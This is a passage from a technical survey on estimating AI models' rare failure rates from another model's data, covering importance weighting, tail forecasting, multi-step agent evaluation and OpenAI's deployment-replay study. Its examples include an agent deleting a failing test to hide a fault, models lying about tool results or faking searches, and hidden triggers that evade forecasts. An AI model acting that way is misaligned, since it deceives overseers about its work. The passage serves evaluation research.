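Here U is the share of the target's output that the reference never produces, which equals one minus the average weight. In the example with the missed dose, the interval runs from 1% to 3%, the failure rates of the two candidate targets. More reference data would not narrow it. If the developer's release limit were 0.1%, this interval could not show that the target meets it, and no interval could unless U were below 0.1%.

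An evaluator who can sample from the target can remove the extra width by having experts grade only the uncovered responses, about 200 in every 10,000. Without those grades, the evaluator needs an assumption to narrow the interval. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume smoothness, which limits how much the expected outcome can differ between cases a given distance apart. They then calculate the highest and lowest values that the uncovered part could contribute. Suppose harm can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, and every uncovered response lies within two units of a graded response that was harmless. The harm of each uncovered response is then at most 0.2, so the uncovered 2% can add at most 0.4 percentage points. On two partly simulated examples, their intervals were valid and narrower than those calculated without the assumption.

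Smoothness is hard to defend for dangerous text, since "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character but can differ greatly in harm. It can also fail for contexts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. An evaluator who tested only the original and assumed that similar questions carry similar risks would have badly underestimated the risk of that rewording.

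Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from intensive-care records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but the records contain more than 20 cases for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. By default, the benchmark assumes that a rarely used treatment works like the average of the well-recorded ones for the same state. This gives a survival rate of 78% both for treatments chosen at random and for the clinicians' choices. If the benchmark instead assumes that every rarely used treatment leads to death, the rate is 1% for random choices and 42% for the clinicians' choices.

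Counting rarely recorded treatments as death gives a lower limit on survival without any assumption. Counting them as survival gives the upper limit, which is 89% for the clinicians and almost 100% for random choice. Alif and colleagues also used a tighter upper limit, which assumes "no hidden benefit", meaning that rarely recorded treatments are no better than the average of the well-recorded ones. They compared pairs of policies in which at least one used rarely recorded treatments. The intervals were enough to tell which policy was better in 6.6% of pairs without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the 46.3% to 24.9%.

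The true values for ICU-Sepsis are unknown, so the researchers tested the method on a sepsis simulator and on Garnet, a family of randomly generated decision problems. When they gave the method the exact outcome probabilities for well-recorded treatments, it settled 152,237 comparisons on the sepsis simulator, all correctly. When it estimated those probabilities from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, its intervals for policies that used rarely recorded treatments contained the true value only 76.4% of the time on the sepsis simulator and 49.3% on Garnet.

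The main cause was error in the estimates for recorded treatments, where the data looked adequate. The interval allows for missing treatments but treats these estimates as exact. The researchers also designed some of the Garnet problems to break the assumption, by making rare actions better than common ones. When they added valid 95% confidence limits for the recorded treatments, the intervals always contained the true value but were too wide to be useful, covering 94% of the possible range on the sepsis simulator and all of it on Garnet.

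Estimating a failure rate for single responses is easier, because the covered part is a single weighted average with the error limits derived earlier. The interval still has to include both those limits and U.

### Choosing where to sample

An evaluator who can run the target, or an altered copy of it, can collect new data instead of relying on the old data. They can draw responses from a proposal, a distribution chosen to make failures common, and reweight them to the target. This is importance weighting with the proposal in place of μ. The ideal proposal produces only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the target, so every weight equals V(π) and one response gives the exact answer. Building it would require already knowing V(π), so practical methods approximate it.

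Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, using language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token when inputs were drawn at random from one of eight distributions. Wu and Hilton computed reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

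Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that favour the chosen token and then reweights the results to correct for this. Two others extrapolate from the model's activations. The better of these splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Recombining them turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

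Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the scoring rule is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real evaluator would not have those probabilities. They rescored the unadjusted estimates with a rule that allows zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. Extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

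Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that moves towards the rare event through a series of easier steps in activation space and multiplies the steps' probabilities. It was more accurate than the older extrapolation method when over- and underestimates counted about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate. The new method assumes a distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its severe underestimates to this distribution's poor fit in the tails.

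### Extrapolating from the most extreme queries

A query can be risky even if its first answer is harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger deployment.

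For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability p of one in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by 0.83. The forecast is about 7 in 100,000 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 3 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several versions of Claude. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. For most tests they used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. A smaller test with repeated sampling also gave accurate forecasts.

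The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the top ten already belong to the tail that matters. A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption, because elicitation probabilities could rise smoothly across every query tested and then jump to 1 for the first query that contains the trigger.

### Altered copies of the target

When a model rarely gives harmful answers to a query, estimating their probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests and generated 10,000 answers to each. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers then estimated these probabilities by sampling from an altered copy of the target model that gives harmful answers more often and reweighting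 the results. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

Some of the estimates, which go as low as 5 in a trillion, are far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on an automatic judge to recognise harm.

Yang and colleagues tested rarer events whose true probabilities they could calculate, such as the appearance of a particular token. They trained a copy of the model to make the event common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and adjusted the penalty based on the effective sample size. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. For ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples were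 enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. For events this rare, the method reduced computation more than 800-fold on average, even counting the computation used to train the copy.

The savings in computation were much smaller for events that involved several tokens. The largest was 35-fold for three tokens in a fixed order and 11-fold for three tokens in any order. For the more common of these events, training the copy took more computation than it saved. Harmful advice is closer to these events than to a single token, since it can take many forms.

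Both methods hold the prompt fixed, so an altered copy will not reveal a failure whose trigger is missing from the prompt. Even for a prompt that can lead to failure, the copy has to produce every important kind of failure, or the problem of missing support returns. Suppose the target fails once in a million responses, and half of these failures are wrong doses and half are false assurances. If the copy gives wrong doses in half of its responses but false assurances only once in 100 million, a wrong dose has a weight of one in a million and a false assurance has a weight of 50.

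Nearly every batch of 1,000 responses from this copy contains about 500 wrong doses and no false assurances, and gives an estimate of about half the true rate. The effective sample size of the observed failures is at its maximum because they all have the same weight. About one batch in 100,000 contains a false assurance and gives an estimate of 5%, which is 50,000 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is 25 times that of sampling directly from the target, even though the copy fails in half of its responses.

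Angell and colleagues guard against missing support by blending the target's probabilities into the copy's at every token, so that the copy can produce anything the target can. Every weight is then finite, but its upper bound grows with the length of the response. If the target supplies 90% of the blend at each token, the bound for a 200-token answer is (1/0.9)²⁰⁰, or about 1.4 billion. Drawing a tenth of the complete responses from the target instead would cap every weight at 10. Even then, false assurances in the example would appear in only about one batch in 17,000, so the usual estimate would still be too low by about half.

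## Why overlap alone is not enough in multi-step tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, and density ratios multiply over actions just as they do over tokens, so weights for whole runs soon become useless. To avoid this multiplication, an evaluator can use methods from reinforcement learning that either estimate the harm still to come at each point in a task or compare how often the two models reach each point. Both can work with far less data than weighting whole runs, but they rely on assumptions that good overlap does not guarantee.

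### A ten-step repair task

Suppose an agent has ten steps to repair a program, and one of the program's tests fails throughout. The agent makes one edit at each step. It can use command A or command B, which leave identical files, or a third command that makes the edit and also deletes the failing test. Deleting the test hides the fault, so it counts as a failure, and an agent can do it only once.

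At each step where the test still exists, the reference model deletes it with probability 1% and the target model with probability 2%. When they don't delete it, the reference model chooses commands A and B equally often, while the target model chooses A 90% of the time. A ten-step run therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% for the reference model and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% for the target model.

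The theory describes such a task with states and actions. A state s contains everything that affects what can happen next, here the step number and the contents of the repository. An action a is the command the agent chooses, and the horizon H is the number of steps.

The largest ratio for a whole run is 2 × 1.8⁹, or about 397, which occurs when the agent deletes the test at step 1 and then uses command A nine times. With 50 steps, it would be about 6 trillion. Nearly all of this growth comes from the choice between A and B, which has no effect on the files.

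### Comparing visits instead of runs

The occupancy dₜ(s, a) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. If h(s, a) is the harm done by that action, and the total harm in a run is at most 1, then

V(π) = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ^π(s, a) h(s, a)

An evaluator can therefore weight each action in the reference's data by an occupancy ratio, without needing the ratio for the whole run. The concentrability coefficient for a multi-step task is the largest of these ratios:

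C∞ = max over t, s, a of dₜ^π(s, a) / dₜ^μ(s, a)

In the repair task, the largest ratio of target to reference probability is 3.6. It occurs when the agent deletes the test at step 1 and uses command A at step 2. This sequence has probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 under the target and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 under the reference. Making the task longer does not raise the maximum ratio.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that this coefficient is never larger than the one for whole runs and can be exponentially smaller. The occupancy of a state and action is the total probability of all the runs that pass through them, so using it lowers the largest ratio, just as grouping texts into kinds does. In the repair task, 512 sequences of A and B lead to the same intact repository at step 10, so their very different ratios are averaged.

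The table shows the standard error of the target's estimated failure rate with 10,000 graded runs.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Weighting whole runs of the reference | 5.5 |
| Weighting each run only up to the deletion | 2.6 |
| Weighting by exact occupancy ratios | 0.56 |
| Grading runs of the target | 0.39 |

These occupancy weights require graders to mark the step at which the agent deleted the test, but graders often give only one label for the entire run. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that an evaluator can estimate the harm at each step by fitting a function to labels that total the harm across each run, if the candidate functions include the true one. The error grows with the square root of the occupancy coefficient and with H^1.5, so having only one label per run does not make the error depend on the ratio for whole runs.

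The evaluator still has to find the occupancy ratios. A short calculation gives them in the repair task, but for a real agent nobody knows how often the target would reach each state.

### Working backwards from the last step

Fitted value estimation avoids ratios altogether. Its central quantity is the value function Qₜ(s, a), the expected harm from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and the target chooses every later action:

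Qₜ(s, a) = h(s, a) + E[Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state. With the test still in place at step 10, the target's expected harm is 0.02. At step 9 it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396, and at step 8 it is 0.0588. At step 1 it is 0.183, which is the target's true failure rate. The evaluator needs the reference's data only to learn what each command does, and takes the probability of each choice from the target.

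A table of values works for this task because it has so few states. Real repositories have far too many, so the evaluator chooses a class F of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, and fits one of them at each step by regression. This procedure is fitted Q-evaluation. Its guarantees usually involve two conditions on F:

- Realizability: the true value function Q^π is in F.
- Bellman completeness: T^π f is in F for every f in F, where (T^π f)(s, a) = h(s, a) + E[f(s′, π)] and f(s′, π) is the average of f over the target's actions in s′.

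Realizability is the natural condition for ordinary regression, and for single responses it implies completeness because there is no next step. With several steps, the evaluator fits step 9, for example, to a slightly wrong estimate for step 10. The exact solution to this problem may lie outside F even if the true value function is inside it. Regression then chooses the function in F that best fits the reference's data, but that function may fit badly in the states the target visits. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, trace the instability to this mismatch, because the backward step is stable when errors are averaged over the target's states, but the regression averages them over the reference's.

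A more flexible class does not solve the problem. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding a single function to F can break completeness. A larger neural network is more likely to contain the true value function, but it also contains more functions whose backward step has to stay inside the class.

When completeness does hold, good overlap is enough. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, cite a typical bound for this case. If total harm lies between 0 and 1 and a task lasts about H steps, the error is at most proportional to

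H · √(C · ln(|F|/δ) / n)

where C is a coverage coefficient no larger than C∞, |F| is the number of functions in the class and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Doubling the length of a task then takes about four times as much data if C stays the same. With whole-run weights, adding ten steps to the repair task would multiply the average squared weight by more than 100.

### Balancing the flow between states

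An evaluator can also estimate the occupancy ratios from the data, using the fact that the probability of being in a state equals the total probability of moving into it. Most of this theory uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step, so that a task effectively lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let X be a state and action from the data, and let X⁺ be the next state with an action chosen by the target. The correct occupancy ratio w satisfies

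E_μ[w(X) · (f(X) − γ f(X⁺))] = (1 − γ) · E_start[f(X)]

for every function f, where the right-hand average is over the target's first state and action. Many methods search a class W of candidate ratios for the one that comes closest to satisfying this equation for every f in a second class, the critics.

With this approach, the evaluator doesn't need to know the reference's probabilities, but W must contain the true ratio and the critic class must be rich enough to rule out every wrong candidate. A standard condition is that the critic class contains Bw − w, up to a constant factor, for every w in W. Here Bw is the ratio that results from moving the data weighted by w one step forward under the target and adding the target's starting share. Van der Laan and Kallus compare this condition to Bellman completeness and consider it quite restrictive.

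### Three constructions that defeat evaluation

Researchers have asked whether evaluators with good data can drop these stronger conditions. The negative results all use the argument from two targets and one dataset, but keep the target fixed and vary the task. The tasks produce almost the same data, but the target's value differs greatly between them.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study tasks in which d numerical features describe each state and action, and every policy's value function is a weighted sum of these features. The data vary as evenly as possible in all d directions. With one step, linear regression would need only a modest sample. They prove that with H steps, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples for a useful estimate.

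In the construction, every step has d/2 ordinary states and one special state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2), which makes its value √(d/2) times theirs. One action in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so an error in the final values grows by this factor at every step back. The target starts in the special state, but the data contain only ordinary states. The only informative observations are rewards of +1 or −1 at the last step.

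For d = 8 and H = 20, the target's value is 0 if the average final reward is zero, and 1 if it is about one in a million. Telling these two averages apart takes on the order of a trillion samples. The same effect appeared on a small scale in the single-response example with feature values of 1 and 3, where an error tripled once. Tripling it at each of ten steps would multiply it by 59,049.

C∞ is infinite in this construction because the special states never appear in the data. The result therefore shows that covering every feature direction is not enough, but it does not settle whether a small C∞ would be enough.

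Foster and colleagues showed that it is not. In their construction, no policy's occupancy ratio exceeds 16, and F contains only two functions, one of which is correct. The target moves from the start to one of many intermediate states and then to a final outcome. It can reach only some of the intermediate states, but the data include all of them equally. Reachable states lead either to a harmful outcome or to a harmless one. Unreachable states lead either to the harmless outcome or to an outcome Z, whose harm label the data never show. There are two versions of the task:

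| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states the target can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of harm from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Harmful outcomes in the data | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Z outcomes in the data | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Harmless outcomes in the data | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The target's failure rate is 25% in version 1 and 50% in version 2, but outcomes in the data have the same frequencies in both. An evaluator could tell the versions apart by seeing what happens when the same intermediate state recurs. But with a trillion intermediate states, 10,000 transitions would almost certainly include no repeats. Foster and colleagues prove that the required sample grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even though the overlap stays the same.

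The value functions do not help either. The harm label of Z is chosen so that all intermediate states have the same value, 1/4 in one version and 1/2 in the other. The class is therefore realizable. It is not complete, because applying version 2's backward step to version 1's value function gives 1/2 for reachable states and 1/6 for unreachable ones. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states.

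These data consist of separate transitions, some from states that no policy can reach. A few complete runs of the target's actions from the start would show whether the failure rate is 25% or 50%. Foster and colleagues proved a related result for data from reachable states, but they left open whether complete runs would make the problem tractable.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that policy evaluation can still fail in the worst case when the data contains complete runs. Their construction has three underlying states at each step. The target moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays. The reference usually takes another action, which leaves it in state 1 or 2 half the time and otherwise sends it to state 3. Each underlying state appears in the data in so many forms that the evaluator almost never sees the same form twice.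 States 1 and 2 also have the same value under every function in F, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart and has to treat them as one.

In the reference's data, this merged state consists mostly of state 1. The target's action in state 1 leads to state 2, which is also in the merged state, so the target appears to stay in the merged state for a long time. In a 50-step task, the merged model gives the target at least a 2.5% chance of being in that state at the end, although the true chance is zero. The reference's chance of being there roughly halves at each step, so the largest occupancy ratio in the merged model exceeds a trillion, while the true C∞ grows only in proportion to H³.

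Jia and colleagues call the ratio in the merged model the aggregated concentrability coefficient. They prove that it determines the worst-case sample size when the evaluator assumes only realizability. In the basic construction, complete runs would still reveal the answer, because the evaluator could see what happens after two successive actions. They therefore repeat each step K times. During the repeats, the state stays the same under the target, while under the reference a coin flip decides whether it stays the same or is redrawn from the reference's usual distribution.

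With K = 20, the chance that the reference keeps its state through all the coin flips is about one in 500,000. The later part of a run then gives almost no information about the earlier part, so complete runs are little better than separate transitions. The repeats do not change the target's failure rate and at most double C∞. The number of runs needed still grows exponentially with H.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary agent task may be much easier. The aggregated coefficient can be smaller than C∞, and it equals 1 if all states at each step merge into one. But an evaluator who knows only that C∞ is small and that F contains the true value function cannot tell whether their task is a worst case or an easier one.

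### What stronger conditions make possible

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, keep realizability and strengthen the condition on the data. Every action must have a probability of at least 1/C_A in every state, and every possible next state must satisfy

P(s′ | s, a) / μ(s′) ≤ C_S

The starting states must satisfy a similar limit. This condition covers every state reachable in one step from any state and action, whether or not the target visits it. It fails in Foster and colleagues' construction because Z is one step from the data but never appears as a starting point.

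Xie and Jiang's method compares candidate value functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups the states and actions to which both functions assign nearly the same values, then checks each candidate against the data as if every group were a single entry in a table. The method eventually compares each wrong candidate with the correct one, which reveals the error. The number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. Xie and Jiang designed the method to find good policies and note that it can be adapted to evaluate a given one. Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee for such an adaptation, using the aggregated coefficient instead of the stronger data condition.

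Data that meet the stronger condition exist for some very large tasks. Xie and Jiang show that if every transition passes through one of d hidden factors, which then determines the distribution of the next state, a suitable dataset has a coefficient of at most d times the number of actions. However, an evaluator who is given the reference's logs cannot choose that dataset.

Amortila and colleagues return to linear value functions and ask which kind of coverage determines the error when completeness may fail. They study a standard method that solves one system of linear equations for the feature weights. Let φ₀ be the target's average features at the start, and let B be the matrix that best predicts the next step's features from the current ones, using the data and the target's actions. Their feature-dynamics coverage is

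C_φ = mᵀ M⁻¹ m, where m = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Bᵗ φ₀

Here M is the average of φφᵀ in the data. The vector m describes where the features would go if the linear prediction were exactly right, and C_φ is small if the data vary widely in the direction of m. For large samples, the error is at most proportional to H · √(C_φ · ln(1/δ) / n). This main term has no factor for the number of features.

An example with one feature shows how sensitive C_φ is to growth in the predicted feature. Suppose the feature starts at 1, its average square in the data is 1, and γ is 0.9. If the predicted feature stays the same from step to step, C_φ is 1. If it grows by 5% a step, C_φ is 3.3, and if it grows by 10%, C_φ is 100. Above about 11%, the sum no longer converges. This growth can come from error in the linear prediction, even when the true feature stays within fixed limits.

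The measure reduces to several older ones in special cases. With a separate feature for every state and action, it equals the average squared occupancy ratio, the multi-step version of C2. With merged states, it becomes a version of the aggregated coefficient, and under completeness it becomes the usual linear coverage measure. Amortila and colleagues also prove a bound with an empirical version of C_φ, which an evaluator can calculate from the data. The bound depends on the true value function being linear in the chosen features, which the evaluator cannot tell from this calculation.

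Van der Laan and Kallus remove the need for completeness in a different way. Their method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), starts with every ratio equal to 1. In each round, it moves the weighted data one step forward under the target and fits a new ratio to the result. An exact update multiplies the KL divergence from the true ratio by at most γ. FORE also uses KL to choose the best fit, so the fitting step does not undo this reduction if the class contains the true ratio. With γ = 0.9 and unlimited data, 50 rounds leave at most about 0.5% of the initial divergence. The intermediate ratios do not have to be in the class, and the method uses no critics.

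FORE still requires the data to cover the target's possible starting points and everything the target could do one step after any recorded point. Foster and colleagues' construction fails this condition because of Z. The occupancy ratio in their construction also depends on which intermediate states the target can reach, so a class of ratios certain to contain the true one would need one function for each possible set of those states. Foster and colleagues give this as a reason why such a class may be too large to help an evaluator who lacks prior knowledge of the task.

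When coverage fails, a variant of FORE counts only what happens before the target first leaves the data. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower limit on the target's value. A lower limit is a cautious estimate of a benefit, but a lower limit on a failure rate can show only that a model is dangerous, not that it is safe. To get an upper limit, the evaluator would have to count the rest of the target's occupancy as fully harmful, as in the intervals for unseen responses.

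### When the state is the whole text

Theories of language models usually treat each token as an action. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both define the state as the prompt plus every token so far. Each state then has exactly one history. For a prompt x and response y, the occupancy ratio at step t is

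dₜ^π / dₜ^μ = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵗ π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / μ(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The occupancy ratio here is the same product of token ratios that makes whole-response weights so variable, so using it does not reduce the variance. Tool outputs do not change this, because their probabilities are the same under both models and cancel in the ratio.

In the repair task, C∞ is 3.6 if the state is the repository. If the state is the full transcript of commands, the intact repository at step 10 counts as 512 separate states, and C∞ is 397 again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use occupancy ratios to improve earlier guarantees for training on human preferences, potentially by an exponential factor, but that improvement also disappears if every state is a complete text.

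The stronger conditions do not help when each state is the whole text so far. Appending a token to a text always gives the same new text, so P(s′ | s, a) is 1. Xie and Jiang's condition then requires every possible next text to have a probability of at least 1/C_S in the data, so there can be at most C_S such texts. FORE's error bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of the log ratios FORE has to represent, and for text that range can grow in proportion to length.

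Pure text generation avoids one of the difficulties because its transitions are deterministic, with each new token simply added to the existing text. Foster and colleagues note that in this case, bounded concentrability and realizability are enough for an existing method. The remaining obstacle for text is the size of the ratio. Agents that deal with users or unpredictable tools can face both problems.

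To get smaller ratios, an evaluator needs many histories to lead to the same state. A repository can work this way because different commands can produce the same files. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning by grouping differently worded proof steps with the same meaning into one semantic state.

The methods above can safely merge histories into one state only if what the environment does next, how harmful an action is and what the target does next all depend on that state alone. A repository's state doesn't capture the harm if the harm is a password that the agent printed in its log. The target's next action can easily depend on more than the repository's state too, because a language model normally reads its earlier commands and comments as well as the current files.

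Suppose each agent first writes a plan, which does not change the repository. The target writes a hasty plan 50% of the time and the reference 10% of the time. The target deletes a test after 10% of its hasty plans and never after a careful one, so its true deletion rate is 5%. An evaluator who treats the repository as the state, and averages the target's next action over the reference's transcripts, gets 1%, because only 10% of those transcripts contain a hasty plan. The occupancy ratio for the repository does not reveal this error. It is 1, because both agents have the same files after planning.

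An evaluator with access to the target model can test for this by giving the model different transcripts that lead to the same repository state and comparing its probabilities for the next action. If the probabilities are close, merging the transcripts is reasonable for that step. An agent that starts each step with an empty context and reads only the task and the current files would meet the third requirement by design.

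## Replaying conversations recorded with an earlier model

When an agent's state is its whole transcript, an evaluator is unlikely to be able to calculate how often the target model would reach each state. Replay avoids that calculation by having the target write only the next response to each recorded prefix, but the prefixes still come from the earlier model. An agent's prefix contains the results of commands the earlier model ran, so the target may start from files with edits it would never have made.

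### The ratio over prefixes

Let d_π(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen user turn has prefix x when people use the target, and d_μ(x) the same probability for the reference. Let F(x) be the target's failure rate after prefix x. Then

V_replay = Σₓ d_μ(x) F(x)  and  V(π) = Σₓ d_π(x) F(x)

If the ratio d_π(x)/d_μ(x) never exceeds C, the target's true failure rate is at most C times the rate measured on the replayed conversations.

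Consider a prefix made up of a user's message u₁, a reply y₁ and a second message u₂. Apart from a constant that depends on the average length of conversations, its ratio is

[p_π(u₁) / p_μ(u₁)] · [π(y₁ | u₁) / μ(y₁ | u₁)] · [p_π(u₂ | u₁, y₁) / p_μ(u₂ | u₁, y₁)]

Here p_π and p_μ describe what users of each model write. The two models' log-probabilities give only the middle factor. The first and last factors would equal 1 if both models had the same users and those users reacted only to the text they saw. But people may bring harder problems to a model with a better reputation, or trust its answers more. For an agent, tool results add further factors, which change whenever the tools change.

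The middle factor is also a poor guide on its own, because it mostly reflects differences in wording that hardly affect whether the next reply is harmful. What the evaluator needs is an average:

V(π) / V_replay = the average prefix ratio among the failures in the replay

In the medicine example, the target steered 40% of conversations into specifics and the older model steered 10%, so the prefix ratio was 4 for those conversations and 2/3 for the rest. The average ratio across the failures in the replay is 1.7, which is the true failure rate of 4.4% divided by the replayed rate of 2.6%. Once the target is in use, an evaluator can measure this average without calculating individual ratios. The evaluator also replays the target on prefixes from its own recorded conversations, then divides that failure rate by the rate on the older model's prefixes.

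### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They worked at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their procedure has five steps:

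1. Choose user turns at random from recent conversations with the old model, and delete everything after each chosen turn.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and take its rate in the replay as the forecast.
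5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 graded every response, simulated and real. Any consistent grading errors affect both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study tests how well replay predicts GPT-5's grades rather than the true rate of harm.

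The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding product Codex and traffic from outside developers' software.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

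### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's usual test on "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. This test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the challenging prompts predicted 7.

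Three of the six changes that the challenging prompts missed were in extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Replay missed only one change, predicting a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2 when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

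Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 category-release pairs, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that errors in the tail can be about ten times larger.

The correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it looks, because some categories are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and a forecaster could predict most of that pattern by repeating GPT-5.2's rates. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating the old rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

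The data did not support the study's main registered hypothesis that replay would beat this previous-rate baseline (p = 0.66). Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The forecasts of 6 March had not beaten the baseline either (p = 0.64). The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
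|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the baseline could not have done. But the scoring rule gives most weight to errors in common categories, and replay lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

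Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to forecast the categories that change a lot, but nobody knows before release which ones those will be. The comparison also favours replay, because a baseline that predicts no change must be wrong by at least that factor in each of the 11 categories.

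In 6 of 9 categories, replay also beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

### Separating prefix shift from a faulty simulation

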